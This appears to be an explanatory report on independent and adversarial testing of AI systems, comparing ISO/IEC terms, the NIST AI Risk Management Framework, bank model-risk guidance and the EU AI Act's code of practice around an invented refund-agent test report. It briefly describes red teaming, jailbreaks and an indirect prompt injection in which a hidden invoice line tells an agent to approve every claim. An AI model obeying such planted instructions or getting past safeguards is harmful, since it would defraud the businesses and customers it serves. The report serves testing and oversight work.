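# Independent and Adversarial Testing of AI Systems: What Risk-Management Frameworks, Auditors and Buyers Accept

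## Who tests, how they test, and who answers for the result

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, but governments, standards bodies and business customers increasingly want more than the builder's own word. They tend to ask for independent testing and adversarial testing. Independent testers have no interests or reporting lines that could bias their judgement. Adversarial testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, as an attacker or misuser would. For example, an ordinary tester checks that a shop's chatbot gives the right opening hours, while an adversarial tester tries to get it to reveal another customer's address.

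Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Part of the difficulty in catching up is that a phrase like "independently red-teamed" combines three separate questions: who ran the test, how hard they tried to make the system fail, and who takes responsibility for the conclusion.

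Independence, adversarial testing and accountability for the result can each be present without the others. A university group that runs a published set of exam questions on a chatbot is independent, but it doesn't attack the system or vouch for anything beyond the score. A developer's security staff may attack their own model for a month and leave the results in an internal file. That work is adversarial, but no outsider takes part and nobody signs for the result. A toaster manufacturer can sign a statement that its product meets a safety standard based on its own routine checks. It then answers for the result, although no outsider examined the toaster and nobody tried to break it.

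### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies defined terms for who does the testing well before chatbots arrived. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), sorts testing by the tester's relation to what is being tested. A first-party tester is the person or organisation that provides the product. A second-party tester has a user interest in the product, as a purchaser does. A third-party tester is a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

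Testing by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC counts consumer groups, central purchasing offices and regulators that enforce consumer-protection law among the bodies that represent users, so a government agency that tests a product for the public's benefit may be a second party.

Writers on algorithm audits use the same words differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under EU law, uses "second-party" for the developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, and "third-party" only for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Goodman (2024) also refers to a "contracted second party" in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*. Readers moving between the two literatures can easily misjudge how independent a test was.

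| Tester | ISO/IEC's term | Usual term in the algorithm-audit literature |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First-party | First-party |
| A consultant under the developer's control | First-party | Second-party |
| An outside laboratory that the developer pays but does not control | Third-party | Second-party |
| The buyer's own testers | Second-party | No settled term |
| A researcher with no contract and no stake as a user | Third-party | Third-party |

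From here on the terms carry their ISO/IEC sense, which is the one that certifiers and accreditors work with.

Whether a paid outside laboratory counts as independent is contested. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and treats impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, separately. A laboratory can be free of the developer's control and still want its business next year. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedent in other fields for auditors whose judgement suffered because the firms they audited had selected, paid or employed them.

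Independence therefore comes in degrees, and most remedies address one particular tie between auditor and company. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists legal liability for false assurance, government selection of the auditor, and rules against selling other services to audit clients. Brundage and colleagues would add mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors, and standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

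### From a test result to a signed conclusion

A test determines one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the further steps needed to decide whether the thing is good enough. Someone specifies a requirement, and a laboratory, inspector or auditor gathers evidence. Someone then reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the product meets the requirement. Someone issues an attestation, a statement that the product meets the requirement, only after that decision. The guide says that testing "does not include an attestation", though it can be the basis for one.

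Their example of a water pipe shows the difference between a test result and an attestation. The standard sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample. The laboratory's pressure reading is a test result. The manufacturer's statement that its pipes meet the standard is an attestation, and in the full sense of the word, an identified person or firm signs it and takes responsibility for it. ISO/IEC cautions that even then the statement is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

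The name of an attestation depends on who issues it and what it concerns. A provider's attestation about its own product is a declaration. A third party's attestation that a product or organisation meets a standard is a certification. Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. An attestation by the buyer, or second party, has no standard name, presumably because a satisfied buyer can purchase the product without issuing one.

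The type of assessment a market requires depends largely on the stakes. Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where a faulty product does little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. US rules for children's products call for independent third-party testing, and the Energy Star label for energy-efficient goods relies on third-party certification. The chain of outside checks ends with accreditation bodies, which attest to their own compliance with the standard for accreditors and are also assessed by their peers.

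"Audit" is the most loosely defined of these terms. The older ISO/IEC definition, which Carnahan and Phelps quote, called an audit a "systematic, independent, documented process". The 2020 edition drops "independent" and requires only an objective evaluation against requirements set beforehand, so a company can audit itself. Goodman reserves the term for independent evaluations. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* also requires an effective external audit to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

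Under any of these definitions, an auditor needs evidence. A finding is a stated weakness or failure together with the evidence for it. Findings and test reports become audit evidence when an auditor judges their relevance and how far to trust their source, then relies on them for a conclusion. An accurate test report can therefore still be poor audit evidence, for example if it covers last year's version of the product.

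### What insiders and outsiders each contribute

The fullest official American discussion of self-assessment and outside evaluation comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The NTIA asked for public comment on AI accountability in April 2023, received more than 1,400 responses, and published its conclusions in March 2024, with Ellen Goodman as principal author.

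NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) says that insiders have better access to the relevant material, and that self-assessment improves a company's risk management because staff have to measure their practices against a set protocol. Internal methods were also more mature than external ones at the time. The benefit of self-assessment depends on whether the results are shared within the company and on "how much management cares about them".

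Outside assessors check management's own view, since a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. NTIA considered independence crucial to public trust in the results. Brundage and colleagues write that a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, and that outside assessors may see too little to judge the risk even if they have no conflict of interest.

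One remedy is to make companies publish their internal assessments, but some commenters objected that staff who expect publication will look less hard for problems, and NTIA accepted that the pressure "may well be counter-productive". Outside audits need agreed criteria, which AI mostly lacked. One commenter thought that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would protect auditors but suit adversarial testing poorly, because its results are rarely a yes or a no.

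In *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA recommended using internal assessments to inform independent ones, and said independent evaluations may be necessary for the riskiest systems. According to Goodman, documentation and access make both kinds of evaluation possible, but evaluation leads to accountability only if consequences follow through liability, regulation or the market.

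### What counts as red teaming

Red teaming is the best-known form of adversarial testing. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term for teams that played the Soviet side in exercises. Computer security specialists later adopted it for people who imitate an attacker against a real network. A useful definition for AI is adversarial testing in which people, tools or both act as the attacker and adapt to what they find. Official definitions have been less exact, and two from the US government differ on who may do the testing.

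The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done "in collaboration with developers of AI" and "most often" by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Because of the qualifiers "often" and "most often", the definition did not strictly require an outside tester or an attack. Elsewhere, the order required NIST to write guidelines that would enable developers to conduct red-teaming tests themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this was broader than the usual meaning in security, which centres on emulating an adversary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Goodman had already copied the definition into the NTIA glossary.

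The other definition comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In *AI Red Teaming*, two of its officials, Spring and Bawa, define AI red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". They mainly wanted to place it within software testing, which engineers have practised for more than four decades. A developer's staff who spend a month attacking their own model are red teaming under the 2023 order but not under CISA's definition. CISA requires an outside evaluator but not an attack, so an outside laboratory that only runs a safety questionnaire could qualify.

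Practitioners also disagree about whether red teaming must be adversarial. Participants at a December 2024 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, generally agreed that it involves adversarial methods, but some people in the field maintain that it need not. CSET also noted that red teaming, however it is defined, can prove that a weakness exists but not that a system has none.

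Red-teaming has been loosely practised as well as loosely defined. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises, on models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. The models are long out of date and the sample covers only what companies chose to disclose, but the methods varied widely. Some teams were hand-picked experts, some were crowdworkers or visitors to a hacker convention, and some were language models prompted to attack other models. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Some crowdworkers kept returning to whichever kind of harmful output was easiest to produce, which left harder attacks untried.

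Disclosure varied just as much. Only half of the exercises led to publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, although one team released all 38,961 of its attacks. Every exercise found problems, including some that more systematic methods seem to have missed. Developers proposed or made various fixes, but no exercise led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suspect this is because an internal team may never recommend stopping a release, given its conflicting interests, while an external team that would recommend it often has no power to make it happen. In *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, tairc proposes naming, before every exercise, the person who will be responsible for the decision it informs.

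### The sample report

The sample report is an invented example for comparing how different regimes would treat the same evidence. A vendor sells a customer-service agent (a language model that can take actions as well as talk) that can issue refunds. The vendor's own security staff buy a tool for automated attack testing, in which software generates the attacks, scores the responses, or does both. The tool sends 2,000 attack prompts to one fixed version of the agent. A model judge, a separate language model that decides whether each response counts as a failure, marks 60 of the attacks (3 per cent) as successful. The tool generates the report, which nobody signs.

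The test is first-party, even though the vendor bought the tool from another company, because the vendor's staff chose the tool and ran it. The method is adversarial, and the exercise would have counted as red teaming under the 2023 order, but not under CISA's definition. NTIA would class it as a self-assessment.

The vendor has made no attestation, and signing the page would not quite amount to one, because the vendor never set a requirement for the agent to meet. Without a requirement, nobody can say whether 3 per cent is a pass. If the vendor had promised in advance that fewer than 5 per cent of such attacks would succeed, and its head of security had reviewed the results and signed a statement that the agent met that requirement, the vendor would have made a declaration. It would still be first-party, but a customer who doubted the model judge's count would know whom to ask.

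## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In 2020 the US Congress passed a law directing NIST to write guidance on managing the risks of AI. NIST held three workshops and released two public drafts before publishing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework is voluntary and is intended for organisations of every size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

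The framework has four functions. GOVERN covers policies, roles and culture, MAP covers where a system will be used and what could go wrong there, MEASURE covers testing and tracking, and MANAGE covers how the organisation responds to the risks it has found. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe an outcome that an organisation should achieve. NIST warns that they are not a checklist and lets each organisation choose the ones that suit its needs and resources, so a company that says it follows the framework may have worked through all 72 subcategories or only a dozen.

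### Who may test under MEASURE 1.3

Under MEASURE 1.3, the main provision on who should assess a system, the organisation involves "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers for the system", independent assessors, or both, in regular assessments and updates. It also consults domain experts, users, affected communities and people outside the team that built or deployed the system, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance".

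An in-house team can satisfy this provision alone, because the wording joins internal staff and outside assessors with "and/or". Insiders qualify as long as they were not front-line developers of the system. They may report to the same manager as the developers, own shares in the company, or have built the previous version. In ISO/IEC's terms, their test would be first-party.

NIST does not define "front-line" either. Suppose an engineer wrote the filter that blocks suspicious refund requests but did not help build the customer-service agent behind it. A company could plausibly count that engineer as an eligible assessor of the agent, even though an attack on the agent is partly an attack on the filter.

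The wording also requires only that assessors be "involved" in assessments, not that they design the test, run it or have the final say on the result. Developers could do all the testing themselves and ask a colleague from another department to review the write-up. The clause on consultation is looser still, since a company that tolerates more risk can decide it needs to consult fewer people.

NIST states a stronger preference elsewhere in the framework. A note to its chart of roles calls it "best practice" to separate the people who build and use models from those who verify and validate them. An appendix adds that, ideally, the people who verify and validate are also different from those who test and evaluate. Testers and evaluators produce results, and the people who verify and validate use such results to decide whether the system meets its specification and suits its intended use. A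 company could follow both pieces of advice using only its own employees, with one group building the agent, another attacking it and a third judging what the attacks showed.

NIST wants some separation because independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. It doesn't explain why it accepts insiders, but the reason may be that the framework is voluntary guidance for everyone, so a rule that only large companies could follow would be unsuitable. A ten-person firm, for example, may be unable to pay for an outside laboratory. Insiders also have better access to the system, as NTIA noted. However, a buyer cannot tell from the words "we meet MEASURE 1.3" whether anyone outside the company has examined the product.

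The framework's use of "third-party" can also mislead. NIST uses the term for outside providers, developers, vendors and evaluators that supply another organisation, so its provisions on "third-party entities" mostly concern the risks of bought-in software, models and data. Under this usage, the vendor of the refund agent is a third party to the shop that buys it, although the vendor's tests of its own agent are first-party.

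### How the wording changed

NIST released the first draft of the framework on 17 March 2022 and the second on 18 August. BSA, a software trade association, compared the first draft line by line with its own framework in a chart that preserves the draft's wording. In that draft, the provision that became MEASURE 1.3 was part of MAP, attached to the judgement that a system's benefits outweigh its risks. An independent third party or experts who were not front-line developers would "ideally" conduct that evaluation.

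| | First draft, March 2022 | Final text, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether benefits outweigh risks, and whether the organisation can manage the risks | Regular assessments and updates |
| Who is eligible | An independent third party, or experts who were not front-line developers | Internal experts who were not front-line developers, and/or independent assessors |
| What they do | Conduct the evaluation | Take part in it |
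| Force | An ideal | An outcome, within a voluntary framework |
| Whom they consult | Experts, stakeholders and affected communities | Similar groups, as far as the organisation's risk tolerance makes it necessary |

The draft accepted non-developer experts as an alternative to a third party, and the word "ideally" made even that a preference. NIST therefore did not drop a requirement for outside testing. The final text is firmer in that it removes "ideally" and makes the assessments regular. It is weaker in that it no longer lists the outside body first and has the assessors take part in the evaluation rather than conduct it.

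The move from MAP to MEASURE also narrowed the role of people with some distance from the project. The draft had them weigh the whole case for the system, including whether its benefits justified its risks. The final version places them under methods and metrics. An assessor may conclude under MEASURE 1.3 that the refund agent fails against 3 per cent of attacks, while someone else decides whether that is tolerable.

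BSA had instead asked NIST to put independent review in GOVERN, among the provisions on accountability, arguing that it matters throughout a system's development. BSA's own framework calls for organising personnel to allow "separate layers of independent review", with people who had not worked on the system reviewing its test documents. Its members would have been comfortable with that model, which needs no outside reviewer. The final GOVERN provisions on accountability do not mention independence.

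### Separate teams and responsible executives

NIST came closer to BSA's position in the Playbook, an online companion to the framework that suggests actions for each subcategory. The entry reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-1.3* suggests that organisations use separate testing teams, set up under GOVERN 2.1 and 4.1, to allow independent decisions and course corrections for the system. It also suggests assessing the "independence and stature" of the people who test and oversee AI, and checking that they have the resources to do the work.

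"Stature" is a useful addition because a junior analyst in a separate department may be free of the developers' control but still unable to delay a launch. The Playbook also suggests examining whether the testing process gives people an incentive to find risks. If the testers' bonus depends on an on-time release, putting them in a separate department will not help much. Both suggestions address weaknesses that the text of MEASURE 1.3 does not, but the Playbook is as voluntary as the framework, and a company can adopt the subcategory without following them.

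The GOVERN function covers responsibility for the outcome. Under GOVERN 2.1, the organisation documents who does what in mapping, measuring and managing risk, and makes those roles clear to its staff. Under GOVERN 2.3, its executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI. This is stronger than the first draft, in which leaders only considered such decisions "ultimately to be their responsibility".

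Even so, it assigns responsibility to a group. No provision requires one named executive to sign the test findings or state that the system met a requirement. BSA had recommended that NIST give executives an explicit role in deciding whether a high-risk system goes ahead. Under MANAGE 1.1 of the final framework, the organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed, but the provision doesn't specify who makes that decision.

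The Playbook narrows the gap a little. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for EPIC, a US privacy organisation, sorts the Playbook's suggestions on measurement. One is to document the "go" and "no-go" decisions that accountable parties make, and another is to track how well roles such as a chief model risk officer work. A company that did both would have an internal record of who approved the refund agent and on what evidence, but that record would not in itself be an attestation.

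### Where adversarial testing comes in

None of the 72 subcategories mentions red teaming. The closest is MEASURE 2.7, under which the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. In discussing those qualities, NIST names several attacks, including adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), the poisoning of training data, and the theft of models or data through the system's interfaces. It also extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use". But a company could evaluate security by reviewing its code and access rules, without attacking the system.

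Red teaming appears one level down, in the Playbook. The list that Winters and Fergusson compiled includes red-team exercises that test the system "under adversarial or stress conditions" and examine how it fails and whether it recovers. Organisations are to record the range of conditions they tried as well as the results, and to change their defences in response. One suggested measure is time-to-bypass, which is how long an attacker takes to get past a safeguard. For some purposes, this is more informative than a success rate. For example, even if 97 per cent of single attempts to talk the agent into a false refund fail, a persistent customer may still succeed within ten minutes.

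The *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. In it, NIST describes several kinds of red team. Members of the public can look for failures that ordinary users would run into, and specialists can probe a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. A company can also combine the two, or have people work with a generative model that helps lead the attack. NIST expects human-led and AI-led red teaming to find different kinds of harm, and says the AI-led kind may cost less.

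In the profile, NIST also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before using them in governance and decisions. This matters for automated reports because a list of successful prompts doesn't by itself show which failures are serious, how many share a cause, or whether a real attacker would find them. For the sample report, someone would have to read at least some of the 60 successful attacks and work out what the agent did in each.

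Testers can find a taxonomy of attacks in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), which NIST updated in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they occur. For generative systems, it distinguishes direct prompting, where the attacker types the hostile instruction, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides the instruction in material the system will later read.

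The difference matters in practice for an agent that handles refunds. A tool that sends 2,000 hostile messages through the chat window tests direct prompting, but it may never test what happens when a customer attaches an invoice with a hidden line telling the agent to approve every claim. A reader can use the taxonomy to see that a report omits a class of attack, but the vendor doesn't have to include that class, because NIST sets no minimum coverage.

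### What a score is worth

NIST asks organisations to provide documentation around a tool's output. Under MEASURE 2.1, the organisation records its test sets, metrics and details of its tools. Under MEASURE 2.3, it demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to its deployment conditions, and under MEASURE 2.13, it evaluates whether its metrics and testing processes work. NIST acknowledges that measurements of AI risk can be oversimplified or gamed, and that laboratory results may differ from those in use.

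This surrounding evidence is needed to interpret the sample report's 3 per cent. The Playbook's suggestions in Winters and Fergusson include using confidence intervals to show how much a result might vary. For 60 successes in 2,000 attempts, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.3 to 3.8 per cent. That calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the prompts are a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. Prompts from an attack tool are unlikely to meet either condition, because many will be variations on one another and real attackers will concentrate on whatever works.

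The interval also depends on the model judge's verdicts being correct. If the judge caught only four out of five real failures and raised no false alarms, the true number of failures would be 75, or 3.75 per cent. Checking the judge's accuracy fits naturally under MEASURE 2.13. A company could, for example, have people score a sample of the responses and compare their verdicts with the judge's, but the provision is general and could be satisfied in other ways.

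An accurate average can mislead because it treats all failures alike. In the Playbook entry that myctrl.tools reproduces, NIST observes that classical measures average across test cases, and that focusing on pockets of failure with potentially serious consequences can make risk management more reliable. Sixty failures in which the agent used a rude word produce the same failure rate as sixty in which it paid a stranger, although the payments are more serious.

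NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance, which it considers specific to the organisation and the use. The organisation documents its own tolerance under MAP 1.5 and shows under MEASURE 2.6 that the system's remaining safety risk does not exceed it. This is reasonable for guidance that covers both film recommenders and medical devices, since no single failure rate could suit both. But it lets vendors set their own pass mark, and the framework does not prevent them from doing so after seeing the test results.

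The framework's one instruction to stop applies where a system presents unacceptable risk, such as severe harm that is already occurring. NIST says development and deployment should then cease until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently, but the organisation judges when it has reached that point. This leaves a lot to the party with the most to lose from stopping, given that none of the six exercises Feffer and colleagues examined led a developer to withhold a model. NIST concedes that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives, and relies on senior management to provide them.

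### Testing the claim of "NIST-compliant independent red teaming"

If a vendor's sales material described the sample report as "NIST-compliant independent red teaming", each part of that phrase would go beyond what the framework can support.

There is no such status as compliance with the AI RMF. NIST doesn't certify products, companies or testers under it, and the framework has no procedure for anyone else to do so on NIST's behalf. In the first draft, as BSA quoted it, NIST denied that the framework was "a compliance mechanism to be used in isolation". Private bodies can map their own requirements to NIST's subcategories, as the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents does, but the resulting certificate is theirs, not NIST's. A law or contract can also make parts of the framework binding, but the duty then comes from that law or contract.

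NIST's own wording makes it doubtful that a vendor can call testing by its own staff "independent". MEASURE 1.3 lists internal experts and independent assessors separately, so a vendor that used only its own staff has met the provision through internal experts, not independent assessors. The vendor could fairly reply that the Playbook refers to the independence of separate testing teams, which may well be in-house. "Tested by a team separate from the developers" would be accurate, but "independent" on its own will lead most buyers to assume that an outsider did the testing.

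The Playbook and the *Generative AI Profile* recommend red teaming, but neither defines a standard NIST exercise. The framework does not set qualifications for red teamers or a minimum number of attacks, and it does not require a particular form of report or a signature. NIST has written firmer rules elsewhere, notably in its SP 800-53 security controls, but citing the AI RMF does not make those rules apply.

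A defensible version of the vendor's claim might read: "Security staff who did not develop the agent attacked version 4.1 with an automated tool, following the Playbook's suggestions for MEASURE 1.3 and 2.7. Our chief technology officer reviewed the findings and approved the release." A buyer could check every part of that statement and would see that no outsider took part.

### A successor under a new name

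NIST is replacing version 1.0 of the framework. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*, the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The most obvious candidate for removal is GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity. None of the three topics concerns independent or adversarial testing.

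The framework's name is changing as well. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), federal agencies are to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, but the new official term also covers ordinary AI systems, such as a shop's chatbot.

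On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment and described it as the successor to version 1.0. The draft keeps that version's four functions. Version 1.0 remains the finished edition. A vendor that cites "the NIST framework" should now specify which version it means.

### Effective challenge in banks

The Playbook entry for MEASURE 1.3 refers readers to an earlier source on independent review, SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 as guidance for banks on the models they use to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the incentive to look for a model's weaknesses, the competence to recognise them and enough influence in the bank to get them fixed.

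This differs from MEASURE 1.3, which mainly rules out certain people as assessors. Someone who had no part in building a model may still have no wish to criticise it, or may be easy to ignore. The Playbook's material on testers' incentives and stature seems to come from the same reasoning, although NIST left both out of the subcategory itself.

US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, keeps effective challenge but describes it differently. Challengers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The list no longer includes incentives, though the agencies still mention them as a possible source of conflict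 between the groups that develop and validate models.

The revised guidance separates testing from challenge more clearly than NIST does. Developers may test their own model, together with its users. Validation then examines the evidence, including these tests, normally before the bank first uses the model. Internal auditors, where involved, generally check whether the whole process is rigorous and do not repeat it. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies add that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' position in the organisation. A bank may therefore use its own staff, but it must be able to show that they did more than read the developers' summary.

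The guidance is not legally binding. The 2011 version had a reputation for being treated as a rule, but under the 2026 text, failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model management results in a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The more important limit for the sample report is in a footnote, where the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The revised guidance covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults, but not a language model that talks to customers and issues refunds. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, pointed out that such tools are still subject to the general risk-management expectations for banks. In announcing the change, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information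 on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) announced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI in everyday business. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest (OCC, 2026). Its sixteen components include one on testing and another on internal audit and independent challenge.

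In the examiners' framework, the OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, closer human oversight and tighter limits on what the system can do alone. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By that reasoning, a refund agent deserves more scrutiny than its modest abilities might suggest, because it can move money.

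According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks, though it does indicate what examiners may look at. Neither NIST nor the OCC requires an organisation to hire an outsider to attack a generative system. But a bank has an examiner who can ask who challenged the system and what changed as a result. Most companies that use NIST's framework have nobody to ask those questions unless a customer does.

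Under NIST's framework, the vendor could use the sample report as evidence for MEASURE 2.7, and also for MEASURE 1.3 if the security staff who ran the tool were not front-line developers of the agent. To follow the rest of NIST's advice, the vendor would need to document the tool, check the model judge, compare the result with a stated risk tolerance, and have its executives take responsibility for the decision to release. NIST would not see the report, and the missing signature would not count against it.

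## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and carries fines, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and for AI systems, the finished products that people use. It requires adversarial testing of the most capable models but lets their developers do it themselves. For some high-risk systems, it requires an outside assessor but doesn't require that assessor to do adversarial testing.

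### Adversarial testing in Article 55

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and its harms could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

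The article, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". It doesn't specify who conducts the tests. Annex XI, on the same site, requires the provider to document, among other things, its measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". As in NIST's MEASURE 1.3, "and/or" means that testing by in-house staff is enough.

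Annex XI requires this description only "where applicable", even though Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory for the same companies. The phrase is best read as qualifying the documentation requirement, not the duty to test. The Act doesn't define adversarial testing or set a minimum number of attacks, but a developer that only replayed a list of well-known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) would struggle to argue that its testing was state of the art.

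### External evaluators under the code of practice

Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft, in which signatories would have ensured "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". That draft named the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models, as a possible tester. The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), does not name the office as a tester, but it defines what counts as an independent evaluator and lists the cases in which a developer can do without one.

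Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories have independent external evaluators test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations" for each systemic risk that the developer has identified. These risks always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers complete a full assessment at least before they put a model on the market.

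Under the code, an evaluator is independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions. This is stricter than ISO/IEC's definition, which concerns control and authority. The code doesn't specify when payment becomes dependence. A laboratory could probably accept a fee from a developer that was one of its thirty clients, but probably not from one that provided most of its income.

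Evaluators also need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. They must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. For evaluation teams in general, the code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a record of designing widely used tests, or three years' work in the field. The developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office.

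Under the code, developers must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the risk, access can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because an evaluator who sees only refusals can't tell what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

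*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) objects that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The list of possible kinds of access partly answers this objection, but the developer still decides which kinds a given evaluation needs, and even the 20 days are only an example.

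### When a developer can do without them

A developer can skip external evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

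This exemption does little for a flagship model that clearly outscores its predecessors, but it could cover many smaller releases. A model that was on the market before the code's publication can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever evaluated it. The developer only has to know enough about that model and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. A model that qualifies as similarly safe can later become a reference model itself, so small increases in capability could accumulate over several releases. The code calls for a wide safety margin where the comparison is uncertain, but it doesn't limit how many releases can be linked in this way.

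The other exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The developer must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Under either exemption, the developer justifies the absence of an external evaluator in its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office when the model goes on sale.

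### How far the code joins independence and attack

The same appendix applies to external and internal evaluators. It requires evaluations to assess whether safeguards hold "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking or retraining the model to remove its refusals. Evaluators must also be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. The code therefore comes much closer than Article 55 to requiring a test that is both independent and adversarial.

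The code doesn't assign particular tests to outside evaluators. A developer could have its own staff attack the safeguards while an outside laboratory measured how much the model knew about dangerous viruses. Both would be evaluating the model, but nobody independent would have tried to break its safeguards. Signatories are supposed to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which gives the AI Office grounds to object to this arrangement, but no explicit rule forbids it.

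The code gives automated evaluations as an example of the "lighter-touch" checks that developers run between full assessments. These checks don't have to meet the appendix's standards. A full assessment may also use automated tools, as long as the result is valid, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test.

The Model Report must contain all results relevant to understanding a systemic risk, explain how the developer scored them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are so few that, if 3 per cent of attacks succeed, they will include no successful attack about 86 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must include any individual test run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

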